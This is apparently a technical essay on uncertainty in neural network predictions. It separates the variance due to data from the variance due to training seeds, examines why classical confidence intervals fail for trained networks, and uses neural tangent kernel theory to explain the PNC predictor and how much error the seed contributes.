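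$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

Jain and Bates measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. With two classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has probability 1, to 0.69, when both have probability 0.5. If every network gives both classes probability 0.5, the mutual information is 0 because the predictions are identical. If half the networks give probability 1 to one class and the other half give probability 1 to the other, the mutual information is 0.69.

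Let $p(D,\gamma)$ be the predicted probabilities and $\bar p(D)$ their average over seeds. Jain and Bates add and subtract the average entropy of $\bar p(D)$, which splits the mutual information into two parts:

$$H(\mathbb{E}[p])-\mathbb{E}[H(p)]=\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_D[\bar p(D)]\big)-\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\bar p(D))\big]}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\bar p(D))-\mathbb{E}_\gamma[H(p(D,\gamma))]\big]}_{\text{training}}.$$

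A version of the bootstrap that gives the original records random weights takes the place of fresh datasets. A deep ensemble's usual uncertainty estimate is the training part of the variance, calculated on the original dataset alone.

If the four predictions in the two-by-two example are probabilities of one of two classes, the data part is 0.021 and the training part is 0.022, or 49% and 51% of the total. The shares are close to those for the variance because, according to the large-sample theory that Jain and Bates use, the mutual information for two classes is approximately

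$$\frac{\text{variance of the prediction}}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the true probability. For the example this gives $0.02/0.48$, or 0.042, compared with an exact value of 0.043. The division by $p(1-p)$ means that the same variance counts about five times as much when the true probability is 0.05 as when it is 0.5.

The entropy split also depends on the order of averaging. Averaging over datasets first again attributes 100% of the variation in the example to the data. Jain and Bates average over seeds first, so the seeds' contribution, which they found to be larger than the data's in their experiments, includes the interaction.

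### A general form

Variance and mutual information are both special cases of a more general measure of spread. It uses a Bregman divergence, which is the gap at $a$ between a convex function $\phi$ and the tangent drawn to it at $b$:

$$B_\phi(a,b)=\phi(a)-\phi(b)-\langle\nabla\phi(b),\,a-b\rangle.$$

With $\phi(t)=t^2$ this is the squared difference $(a-b)^2$. With $\phi$ equal to the negative entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, apply a general law of total variance to the data and procedural parts:

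$$\mathbb{E}\big[B_\phi(f,\mu)\big]=\mathbb{E}_D\big[B_\phi(\bar f(D),\mu)\big]+\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[B_\phi(f,\bar f(D))\big].$$

With the squared difference, this decomposition becomes the ordinary law of total variance, and with negative entropy it becomes the split used by Jain and Bates. Here too, the average over seeds is taken first, so the procedural term again includes the interaction between data and seed.

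Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes the value of most Bregman divergences, and it also changes which kind of average is the centre. Alamri and colleagues use the direction in which the centre is the ordinary average, so predictions of 0.8 and 0.6 have a centre of 0.70. In the opposite direction, the centre for the Kullback–Leibler divergence is a normalised geometric mean, which is 0.71 for the same two predictions.

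Alamri and colleagues take the general law from *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022), which uses the opposite direction. That paper shows that calculating bias and variance separately for each value of one source, then averaging the results, underestimates the variance and overestimates the bias by the same amount. For example, measuring the spread across seeds within each dataset leaves out the variation between datasets, which then appears as bias.

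## Which assumptions behind classical confidence intervals fail?

Classical theory can give a regression prediction a valid confidence interval because the data completely determine the fitted line. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to the ages and blood pressures of 100 people. Their average age is 50, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the readings scatter around the line with a standard deviation $s$ of 10 points. Dybowski and Roberts (2001), in *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, give the standard 95% interval for the average blood pressure at age $x_0$:

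$$\hat y(x_0)\pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}}.$$

With 100 people, $t$ is about 1.98. The interval is plus or minus 2.0 points at age 50 and 4.4 points at age 80, because an error in the slope matters more far from the middle of the data. The range for a single 80-year-old's reading is much wider, at plus or minus 20.3 points, because it also includes the scatter. Gruber and colleagues point out that the two kinds of uncertainty don't simply add up, even in this model. Here, 4.4 points from estimation and 19.8 from scatter combine to 20.3.

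### The classical argument

The same reasoning applies to any model whose weights $w$ minimise an average loss. Let $L_n(w)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples and $L(w)$ the average over the whole population. The argument has four steps:

1. The estimate $\hat w$ is the minimum of $L_n$, so it depends only on the data.
2. The population loss $L$ has a single minimum $w_0$, and it curves upwards from there in every direction. The data can therefore identify $w_0$.
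3. At $\hat w$ the gradient of $L_n$ is zero. With enough data $\hat w$ is close to $w_0$, so a linear approximation gives $\hat w-w_0\approx-H^{-1}\nabla L_n(w_0)$, where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures. The gradient on the right is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, with variance $S/n$, where $S$ is the variance of one example's gradient.
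4. A small change in the weights changes the prediction in proportion. If $g$ lists how fast the prediction changes with each weight, the prediction's error is also approximately normal, with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\frac1n\,g^{\top}H^{-1}S\,H^{-1}g.$$

The analyst estimates this variance from the data, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the prediction. For squared error with constant noise variance $\sigma^2$, the formula simplifies to $\sigma^2 g^{\top}H^{-1}g/n$. The simplest case is an average, where $H$ and $g$ are both 1. If we average the heights of 49 people and $\sigma$ is 7 cm, the standard error is 1 cm and the interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 cm.

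A trained network can violate every assumption behind classical confidence intervals. White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that the procedures for training networks are inherently statistical techniques, which made it natural to apply the classical theory to them.

### Training randomness as an extra input

The first step fails because nobody computes the exact minimum. Huang and colleagues call this computation infeasible for deep networks, whose loss is non-convex and whose weights cannot be identified from the data. Engineers instead run a gradient-based algorithm whose result depends on $\gamma$ as well as on the data, and the classical variance has no term for $\gamma$.

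This can matter even when the loss has only one minimum. Suppose a program estimates the average height of the 49 people by repeatedly picking one of them at random and moving its estimate 10% of the way towards that person's height. The loss is lowest at the sample mean, but the estimate keeps fluctuating around it with a variance of $\eta/(2-\eta)$ times the variance of the heights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate of 0.1. This comes to about 2.6 square centimetres, compared with 1 from the choice of people. An interval of plus or minus 1.96 cm around the final estimate would contain the town's true average only about 70% of the time. Gradually lowering the learning rate to zero would fix this.

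The fluctuations need not be normal either. Mukherjee and Fine showed in 1994 that with a constant learning rate and an update after every example, the estimate generally has a non-normal limiting distribution. In an extreme case, outcomes are 0 or 1 with equal probability and the learning rate is 0.5. Each update moves the estimate halfway to 0 or halfway to 1, and in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between them. A normal 95% range with the same variance would run from −0.07 to 1.07, which is wider than the range of possible values.

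White drew on convergence theorems for algorithms of this type. A few years later, Orr and Leen noted that such theorems do not show which of several minima the algorithm will reach.

### Many minima and flat directions

The second step fails because a network's loss has many minima. Some of them differ only in the order of the hidden neurons, and a layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings. These orderings are a serious problem for a confidence interval around an individual weight. Hwang and Ding (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for Artificial Neural Networks*, worked instead with intervals for the network's output, which does not depend on the ordering.

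*Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the function a network computes instead of its weights. It treats the network as a sieve, a family of functions that becomes more flexible as the dataset grows, and recovers asymptotic normality for the fitted function. This handles different weights that produce the same function, but not valleys that contain different functions, such as those Kwok and colleagues found. If two such valleys fit the training data equally well, the data cannot determine which prediction is right.

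Some minima form lines of constant loss. Take a network with one hidden neuron that computes $2\tanh(3x)$, and split the neuron into two identical ones with outgoing weights $a$ and $b$. The new network computes $a\tanh(3x)+b\tanh(3x)$, which equals the original function whenever $a+b=2$. The loss is constant along this line, so one curvature is zero and $H$ has no inverse. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved that every point where a smaller network's gradient is zero produces lines of such points in a larger network. These lines can create plateaus that slow training.

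In this example the problem is easy to fix, because only the sum $a+b$ affects the prediction. It is harder to fix when a network has more weights than training examples. If a network with 10,000 weights is trained with squared error and fits data from 500 patients exactly, the loss curves in at most 500 directions at that fit. The other directions, at least 9,500 of them, are flat, and moving the weights along some of them may change the prediction for a new patient.

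For example, suppose one input to a linear model records whether a patient has a pacemaker, and none of the training patients has one. Gradient descent never changes the weight on this input, so the weight keeps its random starting value. The model's prediction for a patient with a pacemaker will include that random value, and training on more patients without pacemakers won't remove it.

The classical formulas give no usable answer for this patient. An analyst might make $H$ invertible by adding a small number $\alpha$ to each curvature. The simplified formula then gives the pacemaker weight a variance of $\sigma^2/(n\alpha)$, so making $\alpha$ ten times smaller makes the variance ten times larger. The full formula, often called the sandwich estimator, gives a variance of zero. The weight's actual variance is the variance of its starting value, which neither formula includes.

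Flat directions can also make the data error non-normal. Suppose an outcome is unrelated to $x$ and a researcher fits $a\tanh(bx)$. The true function has $a=0$, and $b$ can take any value. On each dataset, least squares selects the $b$ that best fits the noise, and because of this selection the prediction error does not follow a bell curve.

### Stopping before the minimum

The third step needs a gradient of zero, but training often ends earlier. Dybowski and Roberts list premature stopping, along with local minima, as a source of error that networks have in addition to sampling variation. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the weight after $T$ steps of gradient descent is

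$$w_T=(1-c)\,\hat w+c\,w_{\text{start}},\qquad c=(1-\eta h)^T.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, $c$ is practically zero when $h=1$, so the starting weight no longer matters. When $h=0.001$, $c$ is 0.90, so the weight has moved only 10% of the way from its starting value to the minimum. Its data variance is less than 1% of what the classical formula assumes, while 82% of the variance of the starting weight remains. If the starting weights average zero and the right value is 2, the trained weight also has a bias of about −1.8.

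Many engineers stop training early, when the error on a validation set begins to rise. The stopping time then depends on how they split the records between training and validation, which is often another random choice.

### Three possible targets

A confidence interval needs a fixed target, and a network's prediction has at least three candidates. If a patient's true risk is 0.38, that is one candidate. The other two are the values that predictions would converge to with unlimited data, which could be 0.37 for the average over seeds and 0.41 for a network that always used the starting weights from seed 42. An interval from 0.39 to 0.43 contains 0.41 but neither of the other two values.

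The classical argument can still partly hold if the target is the limit for one seed. The seed is then a constant, the data are the only source of variation, and an interval based on the data variance for that seed may have correct coverage. But a colleague who used seed 43 might get an equally valid interval for a limit of 0.33, and the two intervals might not overlap. The limit for a seed also may not be well defined, because the same seed produces different batch orders as the dataset grows, and different starting weights if the network grows too.

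Huang and colleagues chose the limit of the seed average as the target of their interval, whereas Dybowski and Roberts chose the true average outcome for a given input. Any bias moves the interval away from the true average, and a bias of one standard error reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to about 83%.

The meaning of a coverage guarantee also depends on which cases the coverage is averaged over. Madrid Padilla et al. (2025) prove in *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* that their intervals contain the true function's value at a randomly chosen new input with a stated probability. Intervals can have 95% coverage in this sense even if they always miss the true value for one patient in 20 and never miss it for the others. Huang and colleagues instead require correct coverage at each fixed input.

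### What the delta method and the bootstrap leave out

The delta method applies step four directly. The analyst trains one network, calculates $g$ and $H$ at its final weights and inserts them into the formula. The result describes how the prediction would shift if new data moved this minimum slightly, but it doesn't account for the possibility that another run would have ended in a different minimum. Rivals and Personnaz, in *Construction of confidence intervals for neural networks based on least squares estimation*, built intervals from the same linear approximation and stressed its assumptions and the need to detect a nearly singular matrix. Dybowski and Roberts also regard the matrix inversion as a possible source of failure.

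The usual estimate of $\sigma^2$ also fails when a large network fits the training data exactly. The estimate is the average squared error on those data, so both it and the width of the interval are zero. In *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, Heskes estimated the noise from errors on validation data instead.

Paass (1992), in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, was an early application of the bootstrap to networks. The method relies on the sample being a good approximation to the population. For a network, the analyst also has to decide which seed to use in each refit, and this determines which variance the bootstrap estimates. In the notation of the three-part sum ($V_D$ for data, $V_\gamma$ for seeds and $V_{D\gamma}$ for their interaction):

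| Seeds used in the refits | Variance estimated | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The same seed every time | $V_D+V_{D\gamma}$, on average over seeds | $V_\gamma$ |
| A new seed every time | $V_D+V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma}$ | Nothing, for a single network |
| An average over many seeds for each resampled dataset | $V_D$ | $V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma}$ |

*A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models* (Tibshirani, 1996) compared the bootstrap with the delta method and the sandwich estimator on several examples. The bootstrap performed best, partly because it captured variability from the starting weights. Heskes trained and stopped each network on its own resampled dataset, so his intervals also account for variation in the stopping time.

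The bootstrap can still give the wrong coverage if the analyst centres the interval on the wrong estimate. Dybowski and Roberts describe a version that centres it on the average of the refitted networks, typically 25 to 200. Averaging removes most of the error due to training randomness from the centre, but the spread of the individual networks still includes it. If training randomness and data sampling contribute equal variance, a nominal 95% interval then covers about 99.4% of the time. Huang and colleagues warn that naive use of the bootstrap mixes the two kinds of variability and doesn't directly give a confidence interval.

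The bootstrap also has problems when a network fits its training data exactly. One form of the bootstrap keeps the original inputs and creates new outcomes by adding randomly chosen training errors to the fitted values. If all the training errors are zero, every new dataset is identical to the original, and the refits differ only because of their random seeds. Another form resamples whole records, but a network that fits every record exactly may gain little from seeing one twice, so each refit resembles training on only about 63% of the data. Jain and Bates instead gave the records random weights that kept all of them in the dataset, partly because they expected networks to capture the data better that way.

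Training randomness is even more damaging to the jackknife, which refits the model $n$ times, leaving out a different record each time. Removing one record normally changes the estimate very little, so the jackknife multiplies the variance of the refits by roughly $n$ to recover the sampling variance. This also multiplies any variance from training randomness by roughly $n$. With 500 patients, an independent procedural variance of 0.001 in each refit would add about 0.5 to the estimated variance, which is larger than any variance a predicted probability can have. Fixing the seed may not help much, because removing a record changes the batches, and even a tiny change can lead training to a different solution.

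### How far coverage falls

Suppose the data error and the procedural error are independent and normal, and let $r$ be the procedural variance divided by the data variance. If the data error has a standard deviation of $\sigma_D$, the total error has a standard deviation of $\sigma_D\sqrt{1+r}$. An interval based on data variability alone extends $1.96\,\sigma_D$ on each side of the prediction, so its coverage is

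$$P\big(|\text{error}|\le1.96\,\sigma_D\big)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+r}}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For an ensemble of $m$ networks, $r/m$ replaces $r$ in the formula, because averaging shrinks only the procedural variance. The table gives the coverage of a nominal 95% interval.

| Ratio $r$ for a single network | One network | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 20 |
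|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92.0% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 61.9% | 85.6% | 92.6% |
| 9 | 46.5% | 75.9% | 89.6% |

Modest training randomness lowers coverage slightly. When $r$ is 0.25, the standard deviation across seeds is half that across datasets, but coverage falls by only three percentage points because the variances add, and the larger source accounts for most of the total.

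By the law of total variance, the variances add even if the size of the seed effect differs between datasets. These differences change overall coverage only slightly. If the data variance is 0.010 and the procedural variance is 0.002 for half of all datasets and 0.018 for the other half, as in the earlier example, coverage is 92.6% for the first half and 75.9% for the second, or 84.3% overall. It would be 83.4% if the procedural variance were always 0.010. But for a dataset in the second half, the interval is much less reliable than the overall figure suggests.

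Collecting more data can make coverage worse, as a rough calculation for Miller and Blume's two-layer network shows. Assume that variation across datasets and variation across seeds both follow bell curves. With 500 patients, the spread was 0.469 across datasets and 0.124 across seeds, so $r$ is about 0.07 and an interval based on data variability alone would cover about 94% of the time. With 5,000 patients, if the spread across seeds had stayed at 0.124 while the spread across datasets fell to 0.145, $r$ would have risen to 0.73 and coverage would have fallen to 86%.

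In general, the data variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the outcome depends on how fast the procedural variance shrinks in comparison:

- If it shrinks faster, $r$ goes to zero and the classical interval eventually becomes valid.
- If it shrinks at the same rate, $r$ stays constant and coverage remains at the same wrong level however large the dataset is.
- If it shrinks more slowly, or not at all, $r$ grows without limit and coverage tends to zero.

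For large $r$, coverage is approximately $1.56/\sqrt r$, so if the procedural variance stays constant, a hundred times as much data would eventually cut coverage to a tenth. The theory of very wide networks partly addresses which of these cases applies to real networks.

The opposite mistake is to base the interval only on the disagreement within an ensemble. Suppose training randomness and data sampling contribute equal variance, and an analyst uses the standard error of the ensemble average as if the networks were independent measurements. A nominal 95% interval would then cover the target about 58% of the time with five networks and about 33% with 20. Coverage falls because each additional network narrows the interval without reducing the error from data sampling.

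### Averaging and the random forest

Statisticians had already dealt with training randomness in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random resample of the records and considers a random subset of the inputs at every split, so a single tree's predictions vary a lot with the seed. But trees take little compute to train, so an analyst can average thousands of them. If the procedural variance of one tree were 50 times the data variance of the whole forest, a 95% interval based on data variability alone would cover about 22% of the time for that tree. Averaging 1,000 trees would reduce the ratio to 0.05 and raise coverage to 94.4%. Statisticians developing theory for forests can therefore treat the algorithm's randomness as negligible and focus on variation from the data.

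The same calculation works for networks but takes much more compute. To keep coverage at 94% or more, the ratio $r/m$ must be no higher than about 0.086. This requires 3 networks when $r$ is 0.25, 12 when it is 1 and 47 when it is 4. Huang and colleagues describe five as a typical ensemble size. If $r$ grows with the dataset, the number of networks must grow too, and each network also takes more compute to train.

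Averaging the predictions of several networks does not remove a bias that all the networks share. The analyst also still has to estimate the ensemble's data variance, and applying the delta method at one network's weights may not give that variance.

### What remains valid

The last part of the classical argument still holds. If the error is approximately normal and centred on the target, an interval with the correct total variance has the correct coverage, whatever the sources of that variance. When data and procedural variance are equal, the interval around a single network only needs to be 41% wider than the classical one. The total variance is difficult to estimate from a feasible number of training runs, and the methods for repairing intervals are designed to do this.

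Some theorems assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Madrid Padilla and colleagues, for example, divide the data into four parts. They fit one network to the average outcome and another to the noise, create artificial outcomes from these two fits, and refit the networks many times. They then use errors on held-out data to set the width of the interval. Their proof assumes that every fit exactly minimises a squared loss, and it does not include a random seed. A badly trained network would probably have larger errors on the held-out data, which would widen the interval, but the guarantee does not cover that case.

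A nearly exact minimum is sometimes enough, but the tolerance is small. Along a direction with curvature 1, moving a weight $\delta$ from the minimum raises the loss by $\delta^2/2$. With 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the weight's standard error is about 0.01. A run that ends one standard error from the minimum therefore has a loss only 0.00005 above its minimum value. Two runs whose losses agree to four decimal places can still give noticeably different predictions.

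Averages over many people are much less sensitive to training randomness than individual predictions. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, proved that researchers can use networks as a first step and still get valid confidence intervals for average treatment effects, such as the effect of mailing catalogues on the purchases of about 300,000 customers. One network predicts each person's outcome, another predicts who receives the treatment, and the error in the average effect depends on the product of the two networks' errors. If each network's typical error is 0.03, the product is 0.0009, while the standard error of the average with 10,000 people is on the order of 0.01. A new seed may change many individual predictions, but it moves the average very little as long as both networks remain this accurate.

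The proof again concerns minimisers, but Farrell, Liang and Misra note in their 2018 preprint that networks are fitted with stochastic gradient descent. The result therefore applies to trained networks only if they are as accurate as the theorem shows the minimisers to be. In a small trial, the product of the two errors may not be negligible, and the seed-switching that Williams and Schuler warn about could still work.

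## What does the theory of very wide networks show?

When a network's hidden layers are infinitely wide, an exact formula gives its prediction after training and separates the seed's contribution from the data's. Ordinary networks are too complicated for anyone to write down such a formula.

### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a network's prediction for training example $x_i$ is too high by $e_i$. A gradient step on this example changes the weights by $-\eta\,e_i\,g(x_i)$, where $g(x_i)$ again lists how fast the prediction changes with each weight. The step also changes the prediction for any other input $x$, by approximately

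$$-\eta\,e_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad K(x,x')=g(x)^{\top}g(x').$$

$K$, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how strongly learning from one example affects the prediction for another. If the prediction at $x_i$ is 0.1 too low, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 and $K(x,x_i) = 0.5$ raises the prediction at $x$ by 0.005.

In an ordinary network, the kernel $K$ depends on the starting weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that as a suitably scaled network gets wider, its kernel approaches one that is the same for every seed and stays constant during training. It stays constant because a very wide network has so many weights that each needs to move only a tiny distance to change the prediction. Training then works like a linear regression with the entries of $g(x)$ as inputs.

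### The trained network as a formula

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on the average squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda\|w-w_{\text{start}}\|^2$, for moving the weights away from their starting values. Let $X$ be the $n$ training inputs, $y$ their outcomes and $s_\gamma$ the function that the network computes before any training. The prediction after training is

$$\hat h(x;D,\gamma)=s_\gamma(x)+a(x)\,\big[y-s_\gamma(X)\big],\qquad a(x)=K(x,X)\big[K(X,X)+n\lambda I\big]^{-1}.$$

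The bracket $y-s_\gamma(X)$ contains the residuals, which are the differences between the observed outcomes and the untrained network's predictions. Kernel ridge regression weights these residuals by the $n$ coefficients in $a(x)$ and sums them to get a correction at the new input. The trained network is therefore its random starting function plus this correction.

Huang and colleagues assumed that the network stays linear throughout training with this penalty. In *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work had relied on the same assumption without proof. They prove it, and show that the gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the width.

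To get the seed-averaged predictor, replace $s_\gamma$ with its average over seeds, $\bar s$, which is zero for the usual initialisations. Subtracting the seed-averaged predictor from the trained network leaves the procedural error:

$$\hat h(x;D,\gamma)-\bar h(x;D)=\big[s_\gamma(x)-\bar s(x)\big]-a(x)\big[s_\gamma(X)-\bar s(X)\big].$$

The outcomes $y$ have cancelled, so the seed's effect depends on the training inputs but not on their outcomes. If two hospitals had patients with identical measurements but different outcomes, a given seed would shift both hospitals' predictions by the same amount. The predictions of infinitely wide networks in a deep ensemble therefore differ from each other just as much when the networks are trained on very noisy outcomes as on noiseless ones, so these differences can't measure the uncertainty that outcome noise causes. The interaction between data and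 seed also comes entirely from the inputs, and it would be zero if every dataset had the same inputs.

### One training point

With a single training example $(x_1,y_1)$ and $\bar s=0$, the procedural error is

$$s_\gamma(x)-\frac{K(x,x_1)}{K(x_1,x_1)+\lambda}\,s_\gamma(x_1).$$

Let $K(x_1,x_1)=1$, $K(x,x_1)=0.5$ and $\lambda=0$. The table follows two seeds through training.

| | Seed A | Seed B | Average over all seeds |
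|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained output at $x_1$ | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Untrained output at $x$ | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Trained prediction at $x_1$, if $y_1=0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained prediction at $x$, if $y_1=0.5$ | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Trained prediction at $x$, if $y_1=0.9$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Both networks fit the training point perfectly, so the seed has no effect there. At $x$, seed A's prediction is 0.05 above the average and seed B's is 0.15 below it, whether the outcome is 0.5 or 0.9.

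The size of the seed effect depends on how close $x$ is to the training point and on the regularisation. To see this, suppose that untrained outputs have a variance of 1 everywhere, and that their correlation between $x$ and $x_1$ is equal to $K(x,x_1)$. The variance across seeds after training is then:

| $K(x,x_1)$ | No regularisation | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the training point itself) | 0 | 0.25 |
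| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0 (unrelated to the training point) | 1 | 1 |

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the seed effect vanishes at the training point but returns as the input moves away from it. Where the kernel between the input and the training point is zero, the network still predicts its random starting value. The pacemaker patient in the earlier example had the same problem.

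In this simplified case, the variance without regularisation happens to equal the posterior variance from a Bayesian analysis with the same kernel. In a real wide network, however, the correlation between untrained outputs follows a different kernel from the NTK, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues note that the spread across seeds is then not a Bayesian posterior variance.

### The PNC predictor

Because the procedural error doesn't depend on the outcomes, a second network can reproduce it from the same inputs with artificial outcomes. Huang and colleagues use this in their procedural-noise-correcting (PNC) predictor:

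1. Draw random starting weights and train a base network on the real data.
2. Replace every outcome $y_i$ with $\bar s(x_i)$, the average output of an untrained network at that input. For the usual initialisations, all these auxiliary labels are zero.
3. Train an auxiliary network on the artificial data, beginning from the same starting weights as the base network.
4. Subtract $\bar s(x)$ from the auxiliary network's prediction. The remainder is the procedural error.
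5. Subtract this error from the base network's prediction.

The formula shows why this works. The base network predicts $s_\gamma(x)+a(x)[y-s_\gamma(X)]$ and the auxiliary network predicts $s_\gamma(x)+a(x)[\bar s(X)-s_\gamma(X)]$. The terms with $s_\gamma$ are identical because the two networks share their starting weights, so they cancel in the subtraction. What remains, after adding back $\bar s(x)$, is

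$$\bar s(x)+a(x)\big[y-\bar s(X)\big]=\bar h(x;D),$$

which is the seed-averaged predictor. In the example, seed B's auxiliary network learns that the outcome at $x_1$ is zero and predicts −0.15 at $x$. Subtracting this from the base prediction of 0.10 gives 0.25. For seed A the calculation is 0.30 − 0.05, which is also 0.25. Two training runs therefore give the result of an infinitely large ensemble, provided that the assumptions hold.

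A network trained on labels of zero still predicts nonzero values between the training points. Gradient descent stops at the nearest set of weights that fits those points, so part of the random starting function remains between them.

The starting function can be cancelled while keeping the starting weights random, as the NTK formula requires. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, subtract the untrained network's output from the model before training. In the linear regime this gives $a(x)\,y$, which equals the seed-averaged predictor when $\bar s$ is zero. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' "shifted network" also removes the randomness of initialisation, and either method needs only one training run.

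### How much error the seed causes

Huang and colleagues tested the PNC predictor on simulated data with 2 to 16 inputs. The outcome was the sum of the sines of the inputs plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The table gives the mean squared error on new cases with two inputs, in units of $10^{-5}$, averaged over ten repetitions. In the last two columns, the difference between one network and the PNC predictor counts as the part of the error due to the seed.

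| Training examples | One network | Ensemble of 2 | Ensemble of 5 | PNC predictor | Seed part | Seed's share of one network's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 42.2 | 36.8 | 30.0 | 45% |
| 256 | 23.8 | 12.5 | 8.86 | 6.22 | 17.6 | 74% |
| 512 | 10.3 | 5.11 | 3.32 | 2.06 | 8.2 | 80% |
| 1,024 | 6.98 | 5.75 | 1.72 | 0.89 | 6.1 | 87% |

The PNC predictor had the lowest average error in every row, although it needs no more training runs than an ensemble of two. It also had the lowest error on three real datasets to which Huang and colleagues added artificial noise. A single network's error on these datasets was 1.3 to 3.4 times as large.

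The ensemble errors can be used to check the subtraction. If the PNC predictor equals the seed average, the error of an ensemble of $m$ networks should be the PNC predictor's error plus $1/m$ of the seed part. With 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, one network's error was 316 and the PNC predictor's was 74. The predicted errors are therefore 195 for two networks and 123 for five, and the measured errors were 191 and 120. The agreement is weaker with two inputs, where the errors varied a lot between repetitions. The standard errors are about 10 for the difference of 30.0 in the first row and about 1.5 for the difference of 6.1 in the last row.

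Seed noise thus appears to shrink as the dataset grows, but more slowly than the rest of the error. How slowly depends on the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Fall in the seed part, 128 to 1,024 examples | Fall in the PNC predictor's error | Seed's share at 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9-fold | 41-fold | 87% |
| 4 | 5.1-fold | 28-fold | 81% |
| 8 | 2.3-fold | 13-fold | 76% |
| 16 | 1.3-fold | 8-fold | 76% |

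With 16 inputs, the fall in the seed part is small enough to be due to chance.

Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization*, explain why seed noise is more persistent when there are more input variables. They prove that a wide network that starts from $s_\gamma$ and learns a function $f$ makes the same errors as one that starts from zero and learns $f-s_\gamma$. The random starting function is very rough, so the difference is rough too, however smooth $f$ is. Rough functions take many examples to learn, especially when there are many input variables. Even with the best choice of stopping time, the squared error falls no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the dimension of the data. At this rate, eight times as much data reduces the squared error 3.5-fold when $d$ is 2 and 1.4-fold when $d$ is 16. Huang and colleagues'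 results follow the same pattern, although they did not choose the stopping time this way.

The seed's share of the error was large in these experiments partly because the outcomes contained little noise. Noisier outcomes would have increased the PNC predictor's error without changing the part due to the seed, so the seed's share would have been smaller. The 87% figure is therefore not a guide to the seed's share in medical records or other data with hard-to-predict outcomes.

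### Does seed noise survive infinite data?

Huang and colleagues say that procedural variability is present even with infinite data. Haußmann and colleagues, in their taxonomy for physics, say that training variability vanishes in the limit of infinite data and perfect optimisation. The NTK formula supports both statements, under different conditions.

With infinite data, kernel ridge regression acts separately on each of the patterns that make up the starting function. Each pattern has a strength $\mu$ (an eigenvalue of the kernel), which is large for broad, smooth patterns and small for fine wiggles. The share of a pattern that remains after training is

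$$\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, about 1% of a pattern with $\mu=1$ remains, compared with 50% of one with $\mu=0.01$ and 99% of one with $\mu=0.0001$. The penalty pulls the weights towards their random starting values, so procedural variability persists if $\lambda$ approaches a positive limit as the dataset grows, and fades if $\lambda$ goes to zero.

Huang and colleagues' theory of confidence intervals requires $\lambda$ to have a positive limit. The variance across seeds then approaches a constant while the data variance keeps shrinking, so the coverage of a classical interval around a single network tends to zero. But in their experiments they set $\lambda$ to $10^{-10}$, which explains why the seed noise could keep falling. They chose such a small value because a positive limit also biases the target $h^*$ away from the true function.

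Haußmann and colleagues' condition of perfect optimisation matters too, because stopping training early leaves part of the random starting function in place, even with infinite data. If the dataset is finite, perfect optimisation is not enough to remove it. The two networks in the one-point example both reached zero loss but still made different predictions away from the training point.

The dispute is therefore mostly about which limit to take. An analyst with a fixed dataset faces the seed effect either way, and collecting more data may reduce it more slowly than it reduces the other errors.

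### Limits of the wide-network approximation

The formula assumes that the network is trained on the full dataset until convergence by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Initialisation is then the only source of training randomness, so the formula leaves out the effects of batch order, augmentation and dropout. It also assumes squared error, so it doesn't directly cover ordinary classifiers.

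The theory also can't explain the sensitivity of the image classifiers described earlier. In the formula, the procedural error is proportional to how far the starting function deviates from its average, so a one-bit change in one starting weight should change the predictions by a similarly tiny amount. But Summers and Dinneen found that such a change had nearly the same effect as changing every seed, so their networks were evidently far from the linear regime.

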